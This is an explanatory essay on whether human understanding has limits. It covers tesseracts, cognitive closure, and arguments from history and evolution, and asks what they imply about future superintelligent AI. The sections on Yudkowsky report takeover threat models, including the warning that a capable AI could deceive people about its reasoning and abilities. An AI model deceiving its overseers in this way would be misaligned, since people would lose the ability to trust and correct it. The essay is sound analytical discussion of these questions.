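# Limits of human understanding, and what earlier generations' conceptual gaps suggest about future AI

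## What a limit on human understanding could mean

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether people could, given enough time, understand every fact and theory. Students now learn probability and the geometry of curved space, ideas that the ablest people of earlier ages did not have. Some writers conclude from this history that the human mind has no fixed limit. Others expect artificial intelligence (AI) to think thoughts that people cannot, much as people now think thoughts that their ancestors never had. But "understand" can refer to several abilities, and the two sides often mean different ones.

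### The tesseract

A tesseract is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Sliding a point traces a line, sliding the line sideways traces a square, and sliding the square at right angles to its surface traces a cube. Sliding the cube at right angles to all three of its dimensions would trace a tesseract, but nobody can do this in ordinary space. Interest in a fourth dimension of space dates from the nineteenth century, and *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (Horiike and Fujishiro, 2025) singles out the writings of C. H. Hinton, who used the tesseract to make such a space more concrete.

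A patient schoolchild can work out facts about a tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, without being able to picture one. Each corner can be written as a list of four digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in exactly one place. Four edges leave every corner, and each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. A square face lies in two of the four directions, which can be chosen in six ways, and the other two digits can be fixed in four ways, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 faces. Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between opposite corners as √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, twice the length of a side.

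Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, use the example to distinguish *representational access* from *imaginative understanding*. Representational access is the ability to build an accurate theory or formal description of something, which mathematicians plainly have for tesseracts. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of what the description means, like the grasp anyone has of an ordinary cube, and even mathematicians may lack it for tesseracts. Physicists are in a similar position with curved space-time. Their theory is accurate enough for phone GPS to depend on it, but they do not see space-time curve the way they see an apple fall.

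A few psychologists have tested whether people can get some feel for four dimensions, and the results leave room for doubt. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano had five adults practise on a computer maze whose corridor turned once left or right, once up or down, and once along a fourth axis labelled "hot" and "cold". At the end of the corridor, the players had to point straight back to the hidden entrance. Random pointing would be off by 90 degrees on average, but after weeks of practice at home the players could point with some accuracy. However, in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (2020), a review of such experiments, Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh relay the objection that a player could get the answer by algebra, keeping a running total of the distance along each axis, without any feel for four dimensions.

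A later experiment tried to get closer to seeing four dimensions. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put students in virtual-reality headsets and showed them pairs of rotating wireframe shapes. One shape in each pair was rigid and the other changed shape as it turned, and the students had to pick the rigid one. With the viewpoint fixed, they did about as well on tesseracts as on cubes. When they could move their heads, they scored about 97% on cubes and around 90% on tesseracts. The study found no reliable gap in accuracy, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because the analysis rests on five people and leaves out another who did little better than guess. He, Nguyen and colleagues speak of "3 1/2 D perception" because their observers used four-dimensional information, but nothing yet shows that they fully experienced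 four dimensions. Perhaps, then, imaginative understanding comes in degrees.

People can also perfectly grasp a theory that is false. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly puts the Earth at the centre of the solar system. Quantum superposition, on which a particle can be in two places at once, may be the opposite case, a true theory that nobody grasps intuitively.

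### Cognitive closure

The standard term for a permanent limit comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*. McGinn called a type of mind M *cognitively closed* to a property P, or to a theory T, if and only if M's ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of P (or an understanding of T)". Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and humans may be able to grasp properties that monkeys cannot. A property is still real if some creatures cannot grasp it; electrons, for example, exist even though monkeys cannot understand them.

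Vlerick and Boudry spell out three conditions that a case must meet before it counts as closure:

- The obstacle must lie in the mind. People cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could any other creature in the same place, however clever.
- The obstacle must hold in principle. Running out of time, money or interest does not count.
- The obstacle must be complete, so that no true theory of the thing is available to that kind of mind at all.

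By this standard a problem that has merely stayed open for a long time is not yet a case of closure.

A mind can notice a problem that it can never solve. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain the things we explain with atoms. It might still notice that they needed explaining and remain puzzled forever. McGinn believes that the way human minds form concepts puts people in the same position with the link between brain and consciousness.

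He also distinguishes relative from absolute closure. A problem is relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others cannot, as elementary arithmetic is closed to armadillos but not to people. It is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. The difference matters for AI because a machine might understand a problem that is only relatively closed to people, but not one that is absolutely closed.

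Boudry and colleagues point out that the definition is ambiguous. "A grasp of P" sounds like having an accurate concept of something in the world, while "an understanding of T" could mean making sense of a theory one already has. The claim that humans are closed to the quantum world could therefore mean that we will never have a true theory of it, which looks false, or that we will never find the theory intuitive, which may well be true and is much less alarming.

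### Whose limit, and what kind of limit

A claim about what humans can understand also has to specify what equipment they may use. Boudry and colleagues draw a comparison with the senses. Nobody can see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but instruments detect it easily, so whether we are closed to it depends on whether instruments count. A *scaffold* is anything outside the brain that extends thought as instruments extend the senses, such as writing, notation, a computer or another person. No scientist could simulate the Earth's climate unaided, but scientists do it with mathematical models and computers.

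A community can understand more than any of its members. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the work behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle whose detection took a very large collaboration, but Boudry and colleagues hold that the scientific community understands it collectively. Perhaps, though, each member understands only a part and has good reasons to trust the others about the rest, and calling that "understanding" stretches the word. Human understanding has very few limits if this collective kind counts, but it has limits everywhere, including in ordinary science, if one person must understand the whole.

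It also matters whether the limit is hard or soft. A *hard limit* is a point past which no progress is possible. With a *soft limit*, progress is always possible, but each step takes more resources than the one before. Boudry and colleagues compare the two to a wall and a swamp, and they think the swamp is much more likely. But if costs rise steeply enough, anyone with limited time and money would find a soft limit hard to tell from a hard one. Suppose each new discovery in a field costs twice as much as the last. A thousandfold increase in the budget would then buy only about ten more discoveries, because doubling ten times multiplies the cost by 1,024.

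Writers on AI draw a related distinction between ways a machine might surpass people, best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopedia. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo write in *Quality superintelligence*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had drawn much the same distinction in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce one human insight.

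If people face only a swamp, a fast enough machine will get ahead of them, but only by thinking things they could eventually have thought themselves. In the doubling example, a mind a thousand times faster would be about ten discoveries ahead. If people face a wall, speed won't help a mind built like theirs, and only a different kind of mind will get past it. That mind may need something other than more intelligence. McGinn argues that our descendants could grow far larger frontal lobes and still fail to solve the problem of consciousness if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection, as we do.

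Bostrom adds, however, that a fast mind might design a better one, so in the long run each kind of superintelligence could bring about the other. Similarly, people may build machines that understand things people do not. That would extend what people can bring about, but not necessarily what they understand.

### Four abilities

For any given idea, it helps to think of a ladder with four rungs:

1. discovering the idea unaided, with no help from anyone or anything that already has it;
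2. learning it from a teacher;
3. checking it or using it without grasping it;
4. being unable even to represent it.

People easily confuse these levels, and evidence about one seldom settles another. For example, human biology has changed little in 40,000 years, as Boudry and colleagues observe, and for nearly all of that time nobody had thought of curved space-time. An alien scientist who visited at the start and concluded that humans could never learn about it would have been wrong. Equally, a student who masters the subject in a year of lectures hasn't shown that they could have invented it.

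A failure to learn something may be temporary, so it doesn't prove that a person can never understand it. McGinn means to be discouraging when he compares people who puzzle over consciousness to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity theory, but some five-year-olds learn the theory when they are older.

Quantum mechanics is the usual example of a theory that people use without understanding it. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman thought he could safely say that nobody understood it. Successful use therefore doesn't show that someone understands a theory, though they may come to understand it later. Boudry and colleagues write that beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before they have worked out why.

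The most extreme case is a dog, which will never understand prime numbers because it has no way to form the concept. It is presumably not baffled by them at all. A physicist may find superposition bewildering but still has a working theory of it. McGinn's imaginary creature is both bewildered and cognitively closed, meaning that it cannot form the concepts it needs. Bafflement is therefore a poor guide to which of these positions someone is in, even though it makes claims of closure tempting.

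For the bottom rung, Boudry and colleagues set a severe test for any claim that humans face a ceiling. Anyone who declares a problem permanently closed to us should show that no possible combination of scaffolds, including those not yet invented, would bring us any closer to a solution. It is hard to see how anyone could show that, although a single success would be enough to refute the claim. The test puts the whole burden on the pessimist, but an optimist who had to prove that every truth is within reach would fare no better, because no number of successes can prove that no idea is closed to us.

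Direct examples are no easier to find. A person can refer to a closed idea by description, as McGinn does with "the property P that explains consciousness", but cannot state it, because stating it would require representing it. Evidence about the bottom rung therefore has to be indirect, from theories of what minds can do and from comparisons with other animals. The upper rungs are easier to test. If a machine finds something that people had missed, we can ask whether they would have found it later, whether they can learn it once it is explained, and, if they cannot, whether they can at least check that it is right.

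## Two opposite arguments from what earlier generations could not understand

People can agree about what earlier generations failed to understand and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Optimists argue that we have learned things our ancestors could not have imagined, and they see no reason for that learning to stop. Pessimists think we are now in our ancestors' position, and that future AI will understand things we cannot imagine.

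### The alien anthropologists

Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote *The end of science?*, first told the optimistic version as a story in a 2019 essay for The Conversation. Extraterrestrial anthropologists visit Earth about 40,000 years ago to report on what humans might one day know. They find small bands of hunter-gatherers who know a lot about the local plants and animals but are wrong about nearly everything else, from disease to the stars. The humans have no writing, mathematics or instruments. The aliens conclude that most of the cosmos will always be beyond human understanding. They reason that human eyes detect only light with wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres, and that human brains evolved to think about medium-sized objects in weak gravity and to assume flat geometry.

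In the 2020 version, Boudry and colleagues have the aliens add that this will hold "as long as their biological constitution remains the same". The argument against them runs as follows:

1. 40,000 years ago nobody could think about curved space-time, and evolution offered a plausible explanation of why not.
2. Human brains have hardly changed since.
3. People now have an accurate theory of curved space-time.
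4. So the absence of a concept does not show that the brain cannot acquire it, even when evolution seems to explain the absence.

This argument answers the aliens well. Its second premise matters most, because if brains had improved a great deal, the aliens might have been right about the brains they examined. They erred by studying the brain alone and ignoring its scaffolds. According to Boudry and colleagues, the most important of these is other people.

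They also draw a broader lesson, that confident claims about closure are premature today. This is fair if it means that an evolutionary story isn't enough to establish closure. It doesn't follow that no idea is closed to us, and the thought experiment has a selection effect. Boudry filled the aliens' report with things that people have since come to understand, so it includes only the aliens' mistakes. He could hardly have done otherwise. If some feature of the universe really is closed to us, the aliens would have been right about it, but no human author could have put it on the list.

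### The optimistic meta-induction

The argument so far concerns representational access. Boudry and colleagues make a separate argument about imaginative understanding, which they call an "optimistic meta-induction". The name plays on the pessimistic meta-induction, a well-known argument in the philosophy of science that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false because many successful past theories did.

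In the optimistic version, the philosopher Robert McCauley observes that the ideas that the Earth moves, that tiny organisms can kill people and that solid objects are mostly empty space once offended common sense as badly as quantum mechanics does now, but people got used to them. Boudry and colleagues infer that people may also get better at making sense of curved space-time and the quantum connections between distant particles.

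Boudry and colleagues suggest that this could happen through comparison. People make sense of a strange thing by comparing it to a familiar one, and once the strange thing has become familiar, they can compare something stranger to it. Isaac Newton explained how a planet can orbit the sun by imagining a cannonball fired sideways from the top of a high mountain. More than two centuries later, Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, which had itself seemed bizarre when astronomers first put the sun in the middle. Every such comparison fails somewhere, and physics students later have to give up Rutherford's atom, but by then they have used it to reach the next idea. Boudry and colleagues also report that experts in general relativity, the theory of curved space-time, can acquire some feel for it after years of exposure.

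However, people can get used to an idea without grasping it. Most adults will agree that a table is mostly empty space, but few could say why a cup doesn't fall through it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a way to tell the difference, meant for checking whether the people who approve powerful AI systems understand what they are approving. They look for five capabilities: reasoning about a thing, explaining it, making predictions from it, challenging it, and revising one's view of it when new evidence comes in. They have not yet tried their tests on real decision-makers, but the list seems sensible. By its standard, many people who are comfortable with McCauley's examples would not count as understanding them.

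Quantum mechanics also fits the induction poorly. It is about a century old, and Boudry and colleagues concede that even experienced physicists who teach it may never develop a complete intuitive understanding of it. They also accept that some future theories may make intuitive sense to only a few people, and eventually to nobody.

### The air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, draws a pessimistic lesson from the past. If people in the thirteenth century were shown the correct design of an air conditioner, he argues, they still would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they didn't know.

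An air conditioner pumps a fluid around a closed loop. Indoors, the fluid evaporates at low pressure, which draws heat out of the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside, so it releases heat there and turns back into a liquid. A valve lowers the pressure, the liquid cools, and the cycle starts again. A drawing would show the pipes, the compressor and the valve, but not that squeezing a gas heats it or that a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops. Someone from an earlier generation who didn't know those facts would see no reason for the pipe to run in a loop.

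Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with a different machine, the human brain. People understand it poorly, and it is susceptible to oddities such as optical illusions and hypnosis. He therefore expects that a superintelligence could defeat people by "magic", meaning a strategy they could watch without understanding why it worked. He allows that this might not happen in a very simple domain such as tic-tac-toe.

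Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, returned to gaps between eras in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, cites two of its examples, an ancient blacksmith who learns to build a refrigerator and the Aztecs facing guns. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to attack with "weird technology" that people had not thought possible. In The Listener, a reviewer addresses the complaint that all this sounds like science fiction by asking readers to imagine going back 200 years and describing our world.

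According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, groups such as the Spanish conquistadors came to dominate others through relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning, even though brain size and architecture barely differ between human groups. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's advantages over people to be much larger.

Put together, the ancestor analogy looks like this:

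1. Our ancestors could not have made sense of some of our inventions, even with the full design in front of them.
2. Future AI will be at least as far ahead of us as we are ahead of our ancestors.
3. So future AI will produce things that we cannot make sense of, even with the full design in front of us.

Yudkowsky claims only that thirteenth-century people would not understand the air conditioner from seeing its design. This leaves open whether they could understand it after a course in physics. Such a course could start from something familiar, because people in hot countries had long cooled water by letting some of it evaporate through the walls of clay jars. Most people who own an air conditioner today could not explain it either, though their brains are no different in kind from a refrigeration engineer's. The example shows a difference between people who have learned some physics and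 people who haven't.

### Losing is not the same as failing to understand

The Aztec example supports a claim about who would win a conflict, not about whether the losers could understand the weapon. Many peoples of the Americas later became expert with European guns and horses, but learning such skills after a defeat does not reverse it.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives another of the book's comparisons: we can be sure that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat any human, though we can't say which moves it will play. But people who lose to Stockfish know the rules and can see that they are in checkmate.

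The book also defines superintelligence by performance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) quotes its definition as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of problem that involves predicting or steering events. Such a mind could beat a person at everything even if the person could, given enough time, learn whatever it knew. That possibility matters a great deal to the question of what people can understand, though it would not comfort Yudkowsky and Soares, who think humanity would not survive its first defeat.

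### Teaching calculus to an ancient geometer

We can't teach people from the past, but we can work out in some detail what teaching them would involve. One example is a Greek geometer around 200 BC who knew the works of Euclid and Archimedes. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus nearly 1,900 years later. Could a good teacher have taught it to this geometer in, say, five years?

The geometer has no zero, no negative numbers, no algebraic notation and no coordinates, so he or she would spend the first year or two on what is now school mathematics. The next step would be learning to describe a curve with an equation. The parabola, which the geometer knows as a slice through a cone, becomes y = x². The parabola is a good place to start because the geometer already knows many theorems about it and can use them to check what the teacher says.

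The next step is to find the slope of the curve. Moving a small horizontal distance h from a point x changes the height from x² to (x + h)², a rise of 2xh + h². Dividing the rise by h gives 2x + h, which gets as close as we like to 2x as h shrinks, so the slope at x is 2x. The geometer can test this result against a theorem the Greeks had already proved: the tangent at any point of a parabola meets the axis as far below the vertex as the point is above it. The line through (a, a²) with slope 2a drops by 2a × a = 2a² when followed back a distance a to the axis. Its height there is a² − 2a² = −a², which agrees with the theorem.

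Calculus handles areas just as well. It gives 1/3 for the area under y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1. A horizontal line at height 1 cuts off a piece of the parabola that fits in a box 2 wide and 1 high. The box has an area of 2, and the parts of it under the curve take up 2/3, so the piece has an area of 4/3. A triangle with the same base and height has an area of 1. Archimedes had proved, by an ingenious argument made specially for parabolas, that the piece is always 4/3 of the triangle. The student now gets the same answer in a few lines and, with hardly any more work, can also find the areas under x³ and x⁴ over the same interval, which are 1/4 and 1/5.

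The geometer would probably object that the teacher is cheating by treating h as a real distance when dividing by it, then as nothing when discarding it. George Berkeley, an Irish bishop and philosopher, made this objection in 1734, and mathematicians did not give a fully satisfactory answer until the nineteenth century. We now show that for any error, however small, every sufficiently small h brings the ratio closer to 2x than that, without ever setting h to zero. This answer would suit a Greek, since Archimedes's proofs about areas use similar reasoning.

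A student who made that objection would show one of the five capabilities that Barrett and colleagues look for, the ability to challenge an idea. If the student could also predict the area under x⁵ and explain the method to another geometer, it would be odd to deny that they understood the method.

The figure of five years is a guess. Modern students take longer, but they start as small children and also study other things. Still, nothing in the course seems to require a different brain. The geometer can learn in a few years what took humanity many centuries because the teacher already knows the results and can skip the mistakes made in finding them. On the ladder of abilities, the geometer could not discover calculus but could comfortably learn it.

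### Where the comparison with AI may fail

Each generation has to learn the innovations that separate it from earlier eras. *Cultural accumulation*, a post from the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, describes a twenty-year-old in 2020 as "much better intellectually equipped" than a 90-year-old who had spent a lifetime thinking in 1200. The twenty-year-old owes this to a great many small innovations by other people, having been born with none of them and absorbed them while growing up.

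A gap between people and machines might not close like that. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Mowshowitz quotes a milder version from the book, that a brain and a large language model are different machines in the way a sailboat and an airplane are. If this is right, the ancestor analogy may understate how hard it would be for us to understand an AI, since modern engineers and medieval readers have the same sort of brain. But the analogy can't establish that difficulty, because history only shows how far apart people with similar brains can get. The claim that a gap between different kinds of mind would be hard to close by teaching needs other evidence, such as a comparison with chimpanzees or dogs.

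Different mechanisms can also lead to the same result. A sailboat and an airplane can take passengers to the same island, though only the airplane can cross a mountain range.

Another difference is that people who live alongside an AI can ask it to explain itself, and to try again when the explanation fails. Thirteenth-century people had nobody to ask about the air conditioner. Even a time traveller might have been a disappointing teacher, because most people use far more technology than they can explain. *Cultural accumulation* also finds it implausible that anyone sent back a thousand years would have a chance of taking over the world. An AI may be a better teacher, but Yudkowsky warns that a sufficiently capable one could choose its outputs to deceive people, even about how clever it is. In that case its explanations might be worthless, and people might not notice.

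Lessons also take time. The book's website argues that digital minds could think 10,000 times faster than people. The fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. If it takes 1,000 transistor operations to replace one firing of a neuron, a billion operations a second would do the work of a million firings, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. This is a rough argument about what physics allows, not a forecast. If it is right, the teacher could do 50,000 years' worth of thinking during a five-year course, which is longer than the time since the aliens' visit. By the time the student graduated, the machine would have moved far beyond what it had taught. People would fall further behind each year, even if they could learn every idea.

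One response is to improve the student, by gradually adding memory and processing power to a person's brain until they understand everything the AI does. In a sense, a human being would then have understood it, but this later self might be unable to explain any of it to the earlier one. Most adults are already in this position relative to their five-year-old selves. A five-year-old could learn to turn x³ into 3x² as a game, by moving the little number to the front and writing a number one smaller in its place. The child might play it without a mistake, but would have no idea what the answers were for and could not work out the rule again after forgetting it.

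So people may be able to understand anything, but only if they first become different from what they are now, whereas the ancient geometer needed just lessons to understand what his generation could not.

### Deferring to minds that know more

People who can't follow an explanation may still accept its conclusion, as patients do with doctors. This is fairly straightforward when we posed the question ourselves. If we ask which of two drugs works better, we already know what an answer will look like, and a wiser mind only has to name the drug.

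But a wiser mind might not ask our questions at all. A fourteenth-century physician might have hoped that we would discover which imbalance of the four humours, the bodily fluids then thought to govern health, causes plague. We can't answer, because a bacterium causes plague and doctors no longer believe in humours. Future minds may similarly abandon some of our questions about consciousness or ethics, and may have answers to questions we could not even ask.

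A question that one generation cannot ask may still be answered by a later one. The hunter-gatherers in Boudry's story could not have asked about the curvature of space-time, but their descendants worked it out. In The Conversation, Boudry argues that we can say nothing about questions we cannot yet frame, and that it is arrogant to assume that some will stay unanswered forever. But Boudry and colleagues also say that it would be hubris to assume that science will one day represent and comprehend everything.

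People also need grounds for deferring. Barrett and colleagues note that we can usually justify relying on other people by their proven competence in the field. They think this justification may be weaker for superintelligence, because nobody can yet have expertise in a system that doesn't exist. The geometer had excellent grounds for trusting the teacher, since the new method reproduced two results that the Greeks had already proved. People could likewise test whether an AI's methods agree with what they already know. But this test works only where the AI's results overlap with existing knowledge, and there may be little overlap where the AI has abandoned our questions altogether.

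### What each argument needs from the evidence

Optimists explain well why lacking a concept does not show that a mind is incapable of grasping it. To show that human understanding has no limit, they would need evidence that teaching keeps working as ideas get harder. Ordinary learners, not only a few specialists, should be able to grasp ideas that the ablest people once lacked, and learning them should not take longer than a career. When a machine finds something first, people should be able to learn it and then apply it to new problems. If some ideas stay baffling after generations of good teaching, that counts against the optimists, though a better teacher might still succeed.

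Pessimists need more than examples of people who lacked a concept or lost a war. The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which able people had a correct explanation, good teachers and plenty of time, and still failed to learn something that another kind of mind could grasp. Their case would be almost as strong if researchers found that some fixed feature of the brain, such as a limit on how many things a person can keep in mind at once, blocks certain ideas even when people have pen and paper. Evidence that learning merely takes more and more time and resources would support a weaker pessimism, that people could learn anything a machine knows but would never catch up with it.

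## Arguments from evolution and from the limits of other animals

Many pessimists base their case on biology. Evolution produced the human brain, just as it produced the brains of rats and dogs, which obviously cannot understand everything. It would be surprising if humans were the one exception. Several well-known writers have developed this argument, though they disagree about what sets the limits and where they lie.

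### Problems and mysteries

Since the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky has divided unanswered questions into *problems*, which the human mind can solve, and *mysteries*, which it cannot. Critics call the belief in permanent mysteries "mysterianism", but Chomsky says in his lecture *What Can We Understand?* (2014) that he would prefer "truism".

Chomsky's model is language. Small children learn their native grammar quickly from limited exposure to speech. He attributes this to inborn principles that rule out most conceivable grammars. These principles would also make a language that broke them hard or impossible for a child to learn. He thinks science depends on a similar faculty. Countless theories fit any set of observations, and scientists make progress only because the human mind can form only a limited range of "admissible hypotheses", an idea he takes from the American philosopher Charles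 Sanders Peirce. If the true theory of something lay outside that range, nobody would think of it.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), Chomsky argues that abilities and limits have the same source. The genes that give an embryo arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Rats cannot learn a maze that depends on prime numbers (turning at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, for instance), however much training they get. People cannot navigate as ants and bees do, so a mystery for one species may be simple for another.

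The point about genes shows that a creature can't have every kind of body at once, but not that a mind good at some subjects must be bad at others. Colin McGinn agrees with Chomsky that people have limits, but rejects this explanation of them in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, an essay on his website. He points out that being able to see in front of you doesn't make you unable to see behind you, and that some animals do both.

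The comparison with language is also loose. Jacob, in a review of Chomsky's book *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, observes that children learn to speak without lessons, while science takes explicit teaching, cooperation and public disagreement. Most people who had never been told about primes would probably fail the prime-number maze too, but unlike rats, they could learn about primes from a teacher.

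Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. Scientists in the seventeenth century thought they understood something when they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Isaac Newton's theory had the sun pull on the Earth across empty space, which Newton himself called "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Physicists kept the theory anyway, and according to Chomsky they quietly lowered their aims. They no longer expected the world to make sense to them, only their theories of it. The philosopher David Hume wrote that Newton had returned nature's ultimate secrets to an obscurity in which they "ever will remain".

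Boudry and colleagues find much the same history encouraging, because people got used to Newton's theory. In their terms, physicists had representational access to gravity but lacked imaginative understanding of it. Hume's "ever" was also too strong for the feature that bothered Newton. In Einstein's theory of 1915, nothing pulls instantly across empty space, because changes in gravity spread through space-time at the speed of light. But curved space-time is hardly easier to picture, and it would not have satisfied anyone who wanted a mechanical explanation.

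### Fodor and Pinker

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion from fewer assumptions. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he reasoned that any finite mind must have some built-in structure, and that this structure will constrain what the mind can believe, so there will be thoughts it cannot think. Vlerick and Boudry list Fodor among the pessimists, but Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, denies that Fodor thought any particular subject was closed to us. Both could be right, since a person can believe that every mind has limits without knowing where ours are.

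Built-in structure might also make an idea hard but not impossible to reach, which would be a soft limit rather than closure. Chomsky allows for this when he writes that some theories may be too remote for people to find in practice.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the evolutionary case in *How the Mind Works* (1997). In a passage that Pérez quotes, he writes that natural selection "did not shape us to earn good grades in science class" but to master our surroundings. He adds that knowledge of anything beyond the reach of our hands and eyes takes a lot of effort to get, and that selection favors survival and reproduction whether or not they come with true beliefs. A brain with the spare power to solve the deepest problems would have been a heavy burden on our ancestors and brought them no benefit. These are good reasons to expect science to be difficult and to have started late. But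 many children do well in science class, so a skill can be within our abilities even if evolution did not select for it.

### Parts and laws

McGinn goes further than the others by saying what sort of thing people cannot understand, and why. In *The Problem of Philosophy* (1994), he conjectures that people make sense of a thing by finding its parts and the laws by which they combine, as words combine into sentences and molecules into tables. He calls this way of thinking Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings, or CALM. It may come from language, in which people build endlessly many sentences from a fixed stock of words. Applying the same method to objects in space gives the beginnings of physics.

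Consciousness does not seem to fit the CALM pattern. A pain depends on neurons, but it does not appear to be made of neurons in the way a sentence is made of words. If people can understand only what fits the pattern, they will never understand how a brain produces a pain. McGinn insists that the link is not supernatural. Creatures with different minds might find consciousness easy to explain and digestion very hard to understand.

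McGinn offers this as a hypothesis and cites the state of philosophy as evidence. Philosophers have made little progress on consciousness or free will over many generations. The same unsatisfactory theories keep coming back, and people who work on these problems feel that they lack even the concepts to begin. McGinn thinks we should eventually conclude that human minds aren't equipped for these problems. He compares this to flying, where it is more sensible to accept that humans don't have the body for it than to insist that they would fly if they flapped their arms in exactly the right way.

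People can fly in aeroplanes, although McGinn is right that they cannot fly with their arms. The limits of the unaided body were therefore a poor guide to what people could do with tools. Chomsky similarly concedes that, with instruments, we can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees.

Pérez objects more directly that a long record of failure does not prove that we cannot answer a question, and that questions about the basic constituents of matter and the history of the universe once belonged to philosophy too. She also sees no reason to think that CALM is the only way people can reason. Physics arguably already contains a counterexample. When two particles are entangled, a full description of each one separately leaves out facts about the pair, so the whole is not fixed by its parts, yet physicists have a very accurate theory of entanglement. McGinn could reply that the mathematics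 of entanglement still builds its descriptions out of simple elements by rules. But then consciousness might have such a description too, even if it doesn't feel like something made of parts.

### The price of a brain

The physicist David Wolpert thinks the limits of human understanding are probably severe. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he starts from the fact that high intelligence has been very rare in the history of life. He argues that it is rare because its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits. Gram for gram, brains use far more energy than almost any other organ except the heart and liver. Complexity can't explain the rarity, because eyes and immune systems are also complex, yet common.

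His argument then runs as follows:

1. Because brains are expensive, selection gave our ancestors about the least brainpower that would keep them alive as social omnivores in the African savanna and forest.
2. Suppose that a complete science would take some mental ability that did not help them survive there, and that did not come free with an ability that did.
3. Then selection did not give them that ability, and we don't have it either.
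4. So our science can never be complete.

The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the second step. If a subject requires no special ability of its own, it doesn't matter that evolution favors brains that use fewer resources. Nobody on the savanna needed calculus, yet the abilities people did need, such as planning, counting and talking, turned out to be enough for it. McGinn, who also attributes cognitive closure to the resources brains require, acknowledges this problem. He argues in *Cognitive Closure Generalized* that evolution won't produce a more capable brain than an animal needs, but he grants that people know many useless things as by-products of useful faculties. Knowing how many resources brains use isn't enough to determine whether understanding another subject is also a by-product, so each case has to be examined separately.

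Wolpert asks why brains that evolved to avoid lions can do particle physics. He answers with a feedback loop in which language, tools and culture extended people's thinking, and people used the extra ability to make better tools. He suspects, though, that the loop only enlarged the abilities people started with and added no new kinds. He suggests that the distance from the savanna to modern physics, which looks like a chasm to us, may be a "small divot" beside everything we will never know. He may be right, but we could hardly test a comparison with things we can't conceive of. Wolpert also draws support from logic and the theory of computation.

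### A million species

Wolpert's other biological argument is statistical. We can be sure that every other species on Earth fails to grasp some part of reality, because none understands even our science. We can't be sure of this for ourselves, since we wouldn't know what we were missing. But if every species we can check has failed, we probably fail too. He calls this reasoning "admittedly crude" and compares it to a rule of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

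Laplace's rule estimates the chance that something will happen again. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule gives 1/2 before any trials and 2/3 after one trial in which the thing happened. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance, and that before the first trial every value of that chance was equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the probability that the thing happens *n* times in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the probability that it happens *n* + 1 times in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's answer after *n* trials with no exceptions.

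Suppose we check a million species and all fail to grasp reality fully. Then *s* and *n* are both 1,000,000, and the chance that the next species also fails is 1,000,001/1,000,002. Humans would have about one chance in a million of being the exception.

Someone using the same rule 50,000 years ago would have given humans about a one in a million chance of ever writing, because none of the million other species could write. Humans began writing a little over 5,000 years ago. The rule treats humans like any other species and ignores everything else we know about them. Wolpert's own account of history suggests that this is a mistake, because he thinks the highest intelligence on Earth rose smoothly until around 50,000 years ago and then seems to have jumped.

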